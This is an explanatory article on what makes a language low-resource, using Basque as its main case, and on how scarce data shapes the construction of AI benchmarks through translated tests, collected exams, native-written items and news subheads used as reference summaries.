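# Data scarcity in low-resource languages and its effect on which AI systems get evaluated

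## What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text, little labelled data or little test material for building and checking language software. The term comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language. It describes the data available for a language, not how many people speak it or whether it is endangered. A low-resource language with forty million speakers can have less digital text than a language with under a million.

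The distinction between high- and low-resource languages has mattered more since the arrival of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. LLMs learn from text, and a very large share of that text is in English, although the world has more than 7,000 languages. For most of these languages, scarce data tends to make systems work worse. It also makes it harder to measure how much worse, because tests are made of language data that somebody has to write, translate or collect.

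Basque shows how hard it can be to place a language on this scale. About 750,000 people speak it, most of them in northern Spain and a small minority in southwestern France. *Language Technology for Language Communities*, an overview from the University of the Basque Country, gives a figure of almost one million. The difference may depend on how well someone must speak Basque to be counted. Basque is a language isolate, with no known living relative. It adds endings to a stem where English uses separate words, so *etxe* is "house", *etxean* is "in the house", *etxetik* is "from the house" and *etxeetatik* is "from the houses". A program that matches only whole words will treat these as four unrelated items. The five main dialects differ noticeably, and the common written standard dates only from 1968.

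### Text, labels, tools and tests

Raw text is the first requirement, because an LLM starts by learning to predict the next *token*, a word or fragment of a word, across an enormous collection of text. Researchers usually measure these collections, called corpora, in tokens or words. The largest corpus of standard Basque holds 4.3 million documents and 1.22 billion words, according to *BERnaT* (2025), a study of Basque language models. It draws on web crawls, Wikipedia, the older daily newspaper *Euskaldunon Egunkaria* and a collection of literary books. Most of this is standard, edited prose, so the researchers added a second collection of informal, dialectal and historical writing. A model trained only on newspaper Basque may well have trouble with the Basque that people type to one another.

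A billion words is a small amount of text for training a language model. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) trained even their small experimental models on 100 billion tokens each. Their open collection of web text in almost 200 languages, *HPLT 3.0*, contains 3.2 billion tokens of Basque, about a thirtieth of the amount used to train one of those models.

Labelled data is text to which people have attached an answer, such as a film review marked "positive", a sentence with its translation, or a question with a good reply. A model trained only on raw text can continue a passage but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further on pairs of instructions and replies. According to *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Basque had no large set of such pairs, either written by people or generated by machine at decent quality. The researchers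 had to work from raw Basque text and models that already followed instructions in languages with more data, and they generated synthetic instructions.

Tools are the software that handles a language, such as spellcheckers, programs that split text into tokens or mark the parts of speech, and language identifiers, which decide what language a web page is in. An LLM can run without a spellchecker but cannot easily do without language identification, because corpus builders use it to sort web pages by language. Mistakes at this step affect small languages most. When fluent speakers inspected samples from the collection of Oepen and colleagues, they found that 66 to 75 per cent of the "Bosnian" documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. For Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, the figure was 19 to 31 per cent, and the other language was often Spanish. For English, French and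 German it was at most 1 per cent.

Researchers usually test AI systems with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Every system gets the same items and the same rule, so readers can compare the scores. Scoring is easy when an item has one right answer, as in a multiple-choice exam, but harder when the system writes its own text, such as a summary of a news article, because many different summaries could be good.

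The usual way around this needs a *reference*, a text that researchers treat as the correct answer, and a *metric*, a formula that turns a system's output into a number. Many metrics measure how much the output overlaps with the reference. Suppose the reference is "The council cancelled Monday's events" and a system writes "The council called off events on Monday". Only three of the five words in the reference (*the*, *council*, *events*) appear in the output, so a simple overlap metric gives 0.6, although the two sentences mean the same thing. ROUGE, a common metric for summaries, measures overlap in this way, using single words or longer sequences. With this kind of matching, a Basque word doesn't count as a match if its ending differs from the one in the reference.

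People can instead read the summaries and rate them. Barnes, Perez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Summarization Metrics for Spanish and Basque* to build BASSE, a set of human ratings of summaries in the two languages. They describe the method as slow and expensive, which is why most research relies on automatic scores. Both methods need people with the time and skill to write references or rate outputs in the language.

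### Counting what a language has

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues at Microsoft Research India, 2020) introduced the classification that NLP researchers cite most often when they call a language rich or poor in data. It places languages on two axes, unlabelled and labelled data. It measures unlabelled data by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by the number of datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association.

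In one comparison, Dutch had about 29 million native speakers and Somali about 18 million. Yet Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogue entries, while Somali had 5,500 articles and 2 entries.

Joshi and colleagues plotted languages this way and found six groups, which they named as shown below. The number of languages in class 3 comes from a reprint of the classification in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022).

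| Class | Name | Data available | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Almost nothing of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Raw text comparable to class 5, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion |
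| 5 | Winners | A dominant web presence and heavy investment | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 5 includes English, Spanish, German, Japanese and French. Class 0 contains 88 per cent of the 2,485 languages in the scheme, and most of the several thousand languages outside the scheme would presumably belong there too. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) still uses these classes to show how unevenly benchmarks are spread across languages.

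The method counts a dataset as one unit whether it contains a thousand sentences or a million, which matters a good deal for Basque. Joshi and colleagues chose this because tasks differ too much for a common measure of size. A translation system may need millions of examples and a question-answering system around a hundred thousand, while speech data are measured in hours. The count therefore shows how many resources people have made, which is not the same as how much text there is to train on.

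The European Language Equality project, an EU-funded effort to compare the digital support of Europe's languages, started from a different catalogue. Giagkou, Lynn and colleagues (2023), in *European Language Technology in 2022/2023*, went through more than 11,500 entries in the European Language Grid, an online register of datasets and software. They looked at 87 languages and twelve kinds of resource, among them text corpora, language models, translation systems and speech software. For each kind they worked out the share of entries that covered a given language, and they used the average to place the language at one of four levels:

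- weak or no support, below 3 per cent;
- fragmentary support, from 3 to 10 per cent;
- moderate support, from 10 to 30 per cent;
- good support, 30 per cent or more.

Only English had good support, and Spanish, French and German had moderate support. Support for Basque, Galician, Icelandic and Welsh was fragmentary, barely above the 3 per cent line. Barnes and colleagues cite this scale when they describe coverage as fragmentary for Basque and "medium" for Spanish.

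The scale measures shares, so a language can double its resources and stay at the same level if the others double theirs. It also gives software more weight than datasets, since software makes up seven of the twelve categories. The register listed spellcheckers, grammatical analysers, speech engines and translation systems for Basque, but no tools for summarisation, text generation, information extraction or conversation.

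Neither scheme directly measures how much text exists in a language. Daniel Gerszon Mahler, an economist at the World Bank, came closer in August 2026 by plotting each language's number of speakers against its number of web addresses. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, English accounts for nearly half of all addresses, and languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. But an address may lead to one line or a whole book, so corpus size is a more precise measure.

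Oepen and colleagues' collection has 16 trillion tokens of English, 658 billion of Spanish and 3.2 billion of Basque, or about 5,000 English tokens and 200 Spanish tokens for each Basque one. *FineWeb2* (2025), a non-English web corpus, has 261.5 billion words of Spanish and 712 million of Basque.

How scarce a language's text appears depends on the unit used to count it. In words, the Spanish part of *FineWeb2* is about 370 times the size of the Basque part. Oepen and colleagues also counted the same text in tokens and found a ratio of about 220. The ratio is smaller because Basque expresses in one word what Spanish expresses in several, and the software that splits text into tokens divides the long Basque words into roughly two tokens each, compared with 1.3 for Spanish words.

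Some languages have far less text in the same corpus. *INDICPARAM* (Maheshwari, Sharma et al., 2025), a benchmark for eleven languages of the Indian subcontinent, lists 0.8 million words for Santali, which has 7.7 million speakers, and 0.6 million for Dogri, which has 2.8 million speakers. Santali therefore has about one word of web text for every ten speakers, compared with around 950 words per speaker for Basque.

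Even these counts overstate how well small languages are covered, because the text is often of one kind. Up to 25 of the language collections in *HPLT 3.0*, many of them for African languages, draw more than half of their documents from biblical websites. A model can learn spelling and some grammar from scripture, but scripture contains little about football, tax forms or the weather.

### Where Basque falls

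The classes in the table come from Joshi's 2020 scheme, and the word counts come from web text in *FineWeb2*. A language's class often doesn't match its word count.

| Language | Class | Words of web text |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 4 | 588.6 billion |
| Spanish | 5 | 261.5 billion |
| Slovene | 0 | 7.7 billion |
| Nepali | 1 | 1.6 billion |
| Telugu | 1 | 891 million |
| Basque | 4 | 712 million |
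| Sinhala | 0 | 512 million |

Basque is in the same class as Russian, which has more than 800 times as much web text. It is three classes above Telugu and Nepali, which both have more text than Basque. The reprinted classification lists Slovene, which has ten times as much text as Basque, as an example of class 0.

Part of the mismatch arises because the classes reflect the catalogues and Wikipedia of 2020, and languages have gained text since then. That cannot explain why Basque ranks so high. The likelier reason is that the scheme counts resources without measuring their size. Research groups at the University of the Basque Country and other public bodies have spent some thirty years producing annotated texts, dictionaries and software, which increase the number of catalogue entries. The amount of web text depends much more on how many people write online in the language, and that number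 is limited because Basque has fewer than a million speakers.

Researchers who work on Basque still call it low-resource. Arranz, Arregi and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Euskorpora*, a plan for a national infrastructure of Basque language data, and say the language has too little data and too few models.

Nigatu and colleagues, in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), reviewed 150 research papers from 2017 to 2023 and found no agreed meaning of "low-resource". Some papers cited poverty or a language's absence from schools and government. Others cited a shortage of speakers, linguists or devices, missing data or software, or a community's lack of say over what researchers build. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data, at 39.8 per cent of the sample, compared with only 6.9 per cent for a lack of online text.

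Languages with similar amounts of data can also differ widely in other ways. Nigatu and colleagues compare Cherokee and Kalaallisut (Greenlandic), both in class 1. Cherokee is endangered and has about 2,000 speakers, while Kalaallisut has about 50,000 and is the official language of Greenland, yet Cherokee has better digital support. The researchers argue that without an agreed definition, nobody can say when a language has stopped being low-resource.

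On that reading, the papers that call Basque low-resource are not necessarily wrong. The term there mostly refers to a shortage of labelled data, instruction sets or text, and Basque is short of all three. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for revising Joshi's classes according to how much text each language has in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. This would bring the classes closer to that usage and would probably move Basque down. Maheshwari and colleagues already sort languages by web text, and they class Marathi, with 1.5 billion words, and Odia, with 334 million, as low-resource. Basque's word count falls between the two.

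By any of these measures, though, most languages are worse off than Basque. It is among the 80 largest languages in a corpus that covers about 1,800, and more than half of the languages in the European survey have weak support or none. If a scoring method fails in Basque for lack of data, there is little reason to expect it to succeed in Santali. A remedy that works in Basque may not work in languages with fewer resources, because it may depend on things they often lack, such as a settled written standard, a newspaper with openly licensed articles, and university departments that can train people to rate texts.

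Some of the difficulty with Basque is unrelated to data scarcity. Metrics that match whole words would handle its endings poorly even if the language had as much text as Spanish. A result that depends on those endings is also weak evidence about Yoruba, a West African language whose words seldom change form.

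## How test sets are built when data are scarce

A benchmark needs test items and correct answers, and a language with little data usually has few of either. Researchers have four main ways to get them. They can translate an existing English test, collect exams and quizzes that speakers of the language already use, ask native speakers to write new items, or turn published text such as news articles into test material. Basque has tests of all four kinds, and the choice of method affects both the scores and the cost.

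### Translating an existing test

A translated test reuses the questions and answers of an existing one, so only the wording has to change. *XNLIeu* (Heredia, Etxaniz et al., 2024) is a Basque version of XNLI, a widely used test of *natural language inference*. Each XNLI item is a pair of sentences, and the system must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first sentence is "Yesterday I saw an octopus at the beach", then "I was at the beach yesterday" follows from it, "Yesterday I spent the whole day at home" contradicts it, and "Octopi are my favourite animals" does neither.

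Heredia and colleagues ran the English items through an online Basque translator, then hired professional translators to correct the output. They released both versions, so readers can see what the corrections changed. The software translated "No, I live off campus" as *ez naiz campusetik kanpo bizi*, which means "I don't live off campus." Basque uses *ez* for both "no" and "not", and the software seems to have attached it to the verb. A reader who hasn't seen the English wouldn't notice the error, but the answer key is still based on the English sentence, so a system that understands the Basque perfectly may be marked wrong. In another item "I was still scared" became "I am still scared", and in a third "I like feeling myself" became "I like the vessel myself". Most often, such errors turned a pair of sentences with a clear relation into a pair with none.

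Researchers call these faults *translation artefacts*, meaning features of a test that come from translating it. Every model that Heredia and colleagues tried scored lower on the uncorrected version. The best model got 83.8 per cent of the corrected items right and 79.9 per cent of the uncorrected ones, so about four points of its apparent weakness in Basque came from errors in the test. The errors also hid a difference between two multilingual models, which scored 1.1 points apart on the corrected items and tied on the uncorrected ones.

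Corrected translations can be accurate and still differ from what a native speaker would write, a quality linguists call *translationese*. Heredia and colleagues trained three multilingual models on English examples, and then again on the same examples machine-translated into Basque. Training on the Basque versions raised scores by an average of 7.3 points on the uncorrected translated test and 6.9 on the corrected one, but by only 4.9 on a small set of items that Basque speakers wrote. Translated training text probably resembles translated test text. If so, a translated test overstates how much machine-translated training data would help with the Basque that people write.

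In Yoruba, machine translation seems to have raised scores instead of lowering them. MMLU is an English multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) compared human and machine translations of some of its questions in French, Korean and Yoruba. Models generally did better on the human translation in French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine translation in Yoruba. Singh and colleagues suggest that models learn languages like Yoruba largely from machine-translated text, so machine translations are more like their training data than human translations are. This explanation is tentative because they tested only one language at each level of resources. But the Basque and Yoruba results together show that machine translation can shift scores in either direction, so adding a few points to every score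 would not correct for it.

People can also do the whole translation by hand. Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri did this in *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026) to build BasPhyCo, a Basque test of whether a system understands everyday physical events. They started from GITA, an Italian set of 356 five-sentence stories. In one story, George fills a glass with water, puts it in the microwave, turns the microwave on, the water gets hot, and he adds a tea bag. One implausible version swaps the first two sentences, and another has the water get cold. The system must determine whether the story makes sense, which sentences conflict and which physical property makes them conflict. Two linguists also adapted personal names, references to weather agencies and other local details for Basque readers as part of the translation.

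Bengoetxea and colleagues then used a language model to convert the stories into the Western dialect, which differs greatly from standard Basque. They prompted the model, one of the Latxa family built for Basque, with a few examples, and a native linguist checked the results. Much of the output was correct dialect. For example, *itzali* ("switch off") became *amatatu*, and the ending *-kin* ("with") became *-gaz*. The output also included a few made-up words that only look dialectal, such as *totame* for *tomate* ("tomato"), and some case endings where no dialect has them.

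The largest Latxa model judged 81.5 per cent of the stories correctly in standard Basque and 80.3 per cent in the dialect. Llama 3.1 70B, a general model of the same size, fell from 84.8 to 74.2 per cent. Bengoetxea and colleagues take this as a sign that models trained on Basque handle its dialects better. That may be right, but a Latxa model also wrote the dialect stories. Singh and colleagues chose Google Translate over a language model for their translations because models tend to favour text they produced themselves. The same bias could account for part of Latxa's advantage.

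### Imported cultural assumptions

Even a perfectly translated question can test the wrong thing. One MMLU question, from the professional accounting section, concerns the "implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose" under the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of rules for commerce in the United States. The question would still be about American law in flawless Basque, and a Basque accountant has no reason to know the answer. A model trained on a great deal of American legal text in English may well answer correctly, and its answer would then count as evidence of ability in Basque. The instructions for MMLU's moral scenarios section also specify US moral standards.

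Singh and colleagues tried to separate questions like these from the rest. They drew 50 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and recruited 200 people to read them in English and mark whether a correct answer depended on knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. At least three people saw each question, and a label was kept if at least half of them chose it. Questions with any of the three labels counted as *culturally sensitive*, and the rest as *culturally agnostic*. Under the guidelines, miles and pounds were regional knowledge, for example, but the rules of football were universal.

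By this method, 792 questions (28 per cent) were culturally sensitive. The share was 68 per cent in the humanities and about 3 per cent in science and mathematics. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9 per cent concerned North America or Europe. Among those that needed knowledge of Western culture, 73.9 per cent concerned the United States.

Singh and colleagues then applied the labels to translations of the same questions in 41 other languages, not including Basque. They ranked 14 models on the whole sample and on each part separately. The ranking on the agnostic questions differed from the overall one by an average of 3.4 changes of rank per language, and the ranking on the sensitive questions by 5.7. They conclude that culturally specific questions distort the rankings. The results only partly support this, because the agnostic questions make up 72 per cent of the whole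 sample, so a ranking based on them would stay close to the overall one. The sensitive questions are fewer, so their ranking would differ more even if culture had no effect.

The culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic parts also differ in subject. Science and mathematics make up 45 per cent of the agnostic questions and 3 per cent of the sensitive ones. This probably explains why models scored higher on average on the sensitive questions, since they tend to do better in the humanities and social sciences than in the sciences. In a smaller version, with 200 questions of each kind per language, models scored higher on the agnostic questions.

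The labels still let anyone who reports a score in Sinhala or Swahili say how much of it rests on knowledge of the United States. But labelling can only set aside imported questions, not add local ones. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025), a review of benchmarking practice, describes building tests from local sources as the main alternative. It gives the example of INCLUDE, a benchmark made from local exams with questions on regional history, politics and geography.

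### The case for translation

Despite these problems, translation gives every language the same items, which is hard to achieve any other way. If a system scores 80 on a set of questions in Spanish and 60 on the same questions in Basque, the gap cannot come from one set having harder questions. In BasPhyCo, for example, Llama 3.1 70B judged 87.6 per cent of the stories correctly in Italian, 84.8 per cent in standard Basque and 74.2 per cent in Western Basque. Because the stories are the same, the lower scores in Basque must come from the language or from the conversion.

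Translation costs little and reaches many languages. Singh and colleagues turned one English exam into nearly 590,000 items in 42 languages. For 16 of those languages they used only machine translation. For the others they could draw on professional translators or volunteers. Human reviewers changed more than a third of the machine-translated items they checked. A team can therefore begin with a rough version in many languages and improve it as reviewers become available.

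For *La Leaderboard*, their public ranking of models in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician, Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues (2025) prefer tests written in the language itself. These make up 55 per cent of the 66 datasets, and human translations from English make up another 38 per cent. The remaining 7 per cent are machine translations. The team accepts these because they are more affordable for languages with few resources, but only if a proficient speaker has reviewed all of the text. The paper also notes that human translators often find mistakes in the English original and can remove accidental hints to the answer.

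The cultural objection to translation also has limits. In Singh and colleagues' study, readers found that 72 per cent of the sampled questions required no particular cultural background. A truth table means the same in Basque as in English, and so does a question about vitamin levels in the blood. The case against translation is strong where nobody has checked the wording or where the questions concern one country, but much weaker for a reviewed translation of a mathematics test.

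### Collecting exams and quizzes

Schools, governments and language academies regularly write and mark exam questions. A researcher who collects past papers gets questions written in the language, with official answers, and mainly has to convert them to a common format.

Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024) used this method for Basque in *Latxa*. They had built the first Latxa models by further training Llama 2, an open Meta model that had little ability in Basque, on Basque text. They wanted tests that were free of translation artefacts and covered topics that matter to Basque speakers, so they collected four sets of multiple-choice questions from online games and public exams. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly by the largest Latxa model and by GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Random guessing would score roughly 25 per cent.

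| Test | Source | Questions | Latxa 70B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EusProficiency | Exams for the official C1 certificate in Basque, 1998–2008 | 5,169 | 60.7 | 56.7 |
| EusReading | Reading passages from the same exams | 352 | 50.6 | 75.9 |
| EusTrivia | Online quizzes | 1,715 | 62.5 | 73.1 |
| EusExams | Practice tests for public-sector jobs | about 16,000 | 51.9 | 70.2 |

One EusProficiency item tests what to say to someone eating in a restaurant. The answer is *On egin diezazula!*, roughly "Enjoy your meal", and the wrong options include a word for "good night" and a phrase like "bless you". Translating an English test would not produce this item, because it is about Basque usage. An EusExams question on what legally counts as the property of the University of the Basque Country requires much the same kind of knowledge as the American warranty question, but about an institution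 that the exam's candidates might work for.

Tests like these can reveal what a translated test would probably miss. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.7 per cent on the Basque part of Belebele, a reading test that exists in 122 language variants, but only 56.7 per cent on EusProficiency. The two tests measure different skills, so the gap doesn't mean that either is wrong. Someone who saw only the Belebele score, though, might think that the model had nearly mastered Basque. Latxa did better than GPT-4 Turbo on EusProficiency and worse on every other test in the table. Within EusTrivia, Latxa led on language and literature, with 70.3 per cent against 66.9, but trailed far behind on mathematics and computing, with 46.6 against 84.7. Etxaniz and colleagues conclude that Latxa was more proficient in Basque and GPT-4 Turbo stronger in general ability. Both models are now old, but the tests still separate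 the two abilities.

This approach limits researchers to questions that examiners wrote for their own purposes. The questions in EusExams are for candidates seeking jobs in the health service, the Basque Government, two city councils and the university, so they lean heavily towards administration and local law. More than half of EusTrivia is at primary-school level. One of its questions is how many kilograms there are in a tonne, so a test written in Basque need not contain anything particularly Basque. All four sets are multiple-choice, so they don't test whether a system can write a decent paragraph. Past exam papers may also be in a model's training data, although Etxaniz and colleagues searched their own training text and found no evidence that it contained the questions with their answers.

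The method also needs an institution that examines people in the language. Where one exists, the method can work for languages with far less text than Basque. Maheshwari and colleagues took their 13,207 questions in eleven languages of the Indian subcontinent from a national exam for university teachers and doctoral candidates. They downloaded exam papers and answer keys for 2012 to 2018 from the official website. For papers without selectable text, they used text-recognition software matched to the script, and experts corrected the output by hand. A check of a random 5 per cent of the material found errors in 0.68 per cent of words.

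One benchmark includes a graduate-level test in Santali, a language with fewer than a million words in a large web corpus. But the mix of questions differs between languages. About 28 per cent of the Rajasthani questions test knowledge of the language itself, compared with under 1 per cent of the Gujarati ones, and the rest test facts. Its scores in two languages can therefore measure rather different things, a problem that translated tests avoid.

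### Writing new items with native speakers

Where no suitable exam exists, somebody has to write the questions. Heredia and colleagues did this on a small scale to compare their translated test with a native one. They collected 5,000 sentences from Basque news sites, all published after the models' training data ended. They selected 207 that made clear statements, leaving out headlines, questions and captions without verbs. For each sentence, native speakers then wrote three new ones: one that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. After minor corrections, this produced 621 items.

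The instructions for the native Basque test set asked writers to avoid a known fault of the English original. People who have to write a contradiction quickly tend to add "not" or "never", so a model trained on such items can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees a negative word, without reading the other sentence. In the translated Basque test, *ez* ("not") makes up 1.6 per cent of the words in contradictions and 0.3 per cent of those in neutral sentences. In the native set the figures are 0.45 and 0.37 per cent, so the shortcut no longer works.

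The models that Heredia and colleagues had trained on this kind of task scored about ten points lower on average on the native set than on the translated one. The best model's score fell from 83.8 to 76.4 per cent. Heredia and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the missing shortcuts, and suggest that references to Basque culture may also have made the items harder. The smallest Latxa model's results support the first explanation. It had not been trained on such examples, so it could not have learned the shortcuts from them, and it scored 53.3 per cent on the native set and 50.9 on the translated one. But the two sets also differ in their authors, subject matter and instructions, so the drop does not measure the effect of translation alone.

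The set is also small, at 621 items. A score of 76 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus three points, which is too large to distinguish two similar models. Making the set larger would take more hours from people who know the language well and understand the task, and this work has to be repeated for each language.

### Reusing published text

The cheapest source of native material is text that people have already written for another purpose. Researchers look for published writing that has two connected parts and use one as the question and the other as the answer. For example, many news articles have a subhead, a short text under the headline, which researchers can use as if it were a summary of the article. A program can then collect thousands of items without anyone writing a summary.

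Basque has few good options for testing summarisation. Grandury and colleagues' list of tests from February 2025 includes summarisation sets for Spanish, Catalan and Galician, but none for Basque. Multiple-choice exams can't fill the gap because they contain no reference summaries. Translating an English set would mean translating whole articles as well as their summaries.

Reused text is written in natural Basque, without translation artefacts. But its writer had a different purpose, so the "answer" may not answer the researcher's question. The text may also already be in a model's training data. Etxaniz and colleagues compared Latxa's training data with several Basque tests, including QNLIeu, which pairs questions with Wikipedia passages. They found that 71 per cent of QNLIeu items shared a run of five words with the training data, compared with 1.3 per cent of EusTrivia items. They did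 not count QNLIeu as contaminated, because the questions and answers did not appear beside the passages.

### Why the widest benchmarks are the most translated

Uppadhyay and colleagues audited how researchers had made 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets. They used a language model to extract the details from each paper, then checked them by hand. They counted each dataset once for every language it covers, so a test available in 40 languages counts as 40 instances. Of all instances, 56 per cent were translated from English, 36 per cent were written in the language itself, and 8 per cent were partly adapted. XNLIeu is a clear example of a translated test, and the Latxa suite is a clear example of a native one. BasPhyCo, with its changed names and local references, is close to the partly adapted kind, although its source was Italian.

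When each dataset counts only once, the proportions change to 53 per cent original, 35 per cent translated from English, and the rest adapted or made by a mixture of methods. The translated datasets cover more languages each.

Teams often build test sets for low-resource languages by translating English ones, mostly because this is the cheapest way to add a language. Once an English test exists, a team can make a machine-translated version by running the same software again, and a reviewed version by finding a few people who read both languages. To add a language to a set of local exams, the team has to find suitable exams, if any exist, get permission to use them, extract the text and have a speaker check it. Writing new items requires authors in every language. Teams also usually translate when they want the same items in each language.

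Uppadhyay and colleagues also judged whether each dataset was *culturally grounded*, meaning that it reflects the knowledge and customs of the people who speak the language. A dataset can be written in a language without being culturally grounded, as the question about tonnes shows. The two usually go together, though, because speakers who write their own questions tend to write about what they know. The datasets that covered the most languages were the most translated and the least culturally grounded. Among regions, datasets for sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia were the most culturally grounded, largely because local communities had built tests for their own languages. Datasets for Europe and East Asia depended most on translation, despite those regions' wealth.

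INCLUDE is a partial exception, since it covers 44 languages with questions from local exams. It suggests that a benchmark can cover many languages with native questions when other institutions have already written them. Most of the world's languages have no such exams. In the audit, only about 20 per cent of instances in class 0 of Joshi's scheme, the languages with almost no data, were native rather than translated, compared with about 40 per cent in the richest class. The languages that depend most on translated tests are therefore also those for which machine translation tends to be worst and qualified reviewers are hardest to find.

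## News subheads as stand-ins for summaries

The exams and quizzes that researchers collected for Basque came with official answers. A news article has no official summary, so a system's summary is judged against a reference, usually one person's version. If the reference leaves out where an event happened, a system that also omits the place loses no marks, while one that includes it may lose marks for the extra words.

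For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) hired six freelance writers to produce reference summaries of about 50 words each for English news articles. Each summary took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $4. At that rate a hundred summaries cost $400, which most projects could afford, but researchers who also want to train a summarisation system have usually wanted hundreds of thousands of summaries.

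A few English collections contain summaries written for that purpose. The Document Understanding Conference, a series of evaluations in the 2000s, matched newswire articles with several human summaries each, but its sets are small. The New York Times Annotated Corpus has about 600,000 summaries by library scientists, according to *LR-Sum* (2022), a study that built a news summarisation corpus for less-resourced languages. Few other languages have anything similar, but many have newspapers, which already pay journalists to write short texts to go with their articles.

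### From CNN to Catalan newspapers

The use of these short texts as references began with a corpus from *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), which collected news stories from the CNN and Daily Mail websites to test whether a system could answer questions about a text. Both sites printed a few bullet points with each story. Other researchers later joined each story's bullet points and treated the result as a summary, which gave them about 312,000 articles with references at almost no cost.

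Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built a second English set, XSum, from 226,711 BBC articles. Each article opens with a one-sentence introduction, usually written by the article's author. The BBC marked that sentence with its own tag in the page's code, so a program could extract it as the summary and keep the rest as the article. Narayan and colleagues wanted a test that a system could not pass by copying. A program that takes the first three or four sentences of an article scores well on the CNN and Daily Mail sets but badly on XSum, because 36 per cent of the words in XSum's summaries don't appear in the articles, compared with 17 per cent in the older sets.

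*MLSUM* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to five more languages, using a typical procedure. The team chose one online newspaper per language, including *El País* for Spanish and *Le Monde* for French. Each newspaper had to cover general news, keep a large public archive and publish a short human-written text that a program could find on the article's page. The team used a web crawler to download articles from 2010 to 2019, then extracted the body and the short text from each page. They discarded any pair with fewer than 50 words in the body or 10 in the short text, since these were mostly pages of video or pictures.

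This left about 1.26 million pairs in the five languages. Scialom and colleagues split them by date, with articles up to 2018 for training and articles from May to December 2019 for testing, so a model would rarely be tested on a German report of an event after training on a French report of it. Newspapers own their articles, so the team published links to archived copies of the pages and the code to rebuild the set, and supplied an exact copy on request.

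Segarra, Ahuir and colleagues (2022), in *DACSA*, extended the method to Catalan, with nine newspapers in Catalan and 21 in Spanish. They wrote extraction rules for each site and took only text that a visitor would see. Many pages also carry a hidden description for search engines, but this often seemed to be the opening words of the article, cut off automatically. For the same reason they removed pairs in which the summary nearly repeated the start of the article, using the formula

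f(A, S) = 1 − L(A₁, S) / |S|

where S is the summary, |S| is its length in words, A₁ is the same number of words from the start of the article A, and L is the number of words one must add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. A score of 1 means an exact copy, and the team rejected pairs above 0.9. If a 20-word summary differs from the article's first 20 words in one word, it scores 0.95 and goes. If it differs in three words, it scores 0.85 and stays, so the filter catches only the plainest copying.

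DACSA's crawler captured more than six million articles, but fewer than half ended up in the corpus, which has 725,184 Catalan and 2,120,649 Spanish article-summary pairs. Barnes and colleagues list DACSA among the few non-English datasets with human-written summaries. But people wrote those summaries for newspaper readers, not as reference summaries, and at one or two sentences each, they are about as short as the subheads in MLSUM.

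### The *Berria* corpus

Barnes and colleagues used the same approach to make the first large summarisation corpus for Basque. It has 22,525 articles from *Berria*, the main newspaper in the language, each with its subhead. They extracted the text from the web pages with trafilatura, an open tool that separates an article from the menus and links around it.

The released corpus differs slightly from this description. Barnes's *BasqueSumm*, the corpus's download page, lists a date, web address, topic, title, subtitle and article text for each record. The "summary" field joins the title and subtitle, so the proxy summary is not the subhead alone. This probably makes it a better summary, because subheads often rely on the title to name the event. The page also tags the corpus as having 100,000 to a million items. The corpus may have grown since the paper, or the tag may be wrong.

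By the time of the *Berria* corpus, researchers had used subheads and similar texts as reference summaries for a decade, first in English and then in other languages. Most studies that checked scoring methods outside English had also relied on them. Barnes and colleagues thought this limited how far anyone could trust those studies, so they had people rate the subheads alongside other summaries.

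### The design of BASSE

BASSE covers 45 articles in Basque and 45 in Spanish. The Basque articles come from *Berria* and the Spanish ones from the *El País* articles in MLSUM's test set. Every article has three kinds of summary:

- the original subhead, which makes 45 per language;
- summaries by the study's own annotators, which make 75 per language, because three people each summarised the first 15 articles and one person summarised each of the other 30;
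- summaries by five language models, each with four prompts, which make 900 per language.

That gives 1,020 texts per language and 2,040 in all. The models were Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Reka, Command R+ and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. One prompt asked for a summary. Another asked the model to think about the most important content and use that. The 5W1H prompt told the model to say who did what, when, where, why and how. The last prompt put "tldr" ("too long; didn't read") after the article. Barnes and colleagues wrote the prompts in Basque and Spanish because English prompts had produced English summaries in early trials. They did not try to get the best out of each model, since they wanted good and bad summaries to rate. Some outputs were very bad, and 54 of the 900 meant to be in Basque were not.

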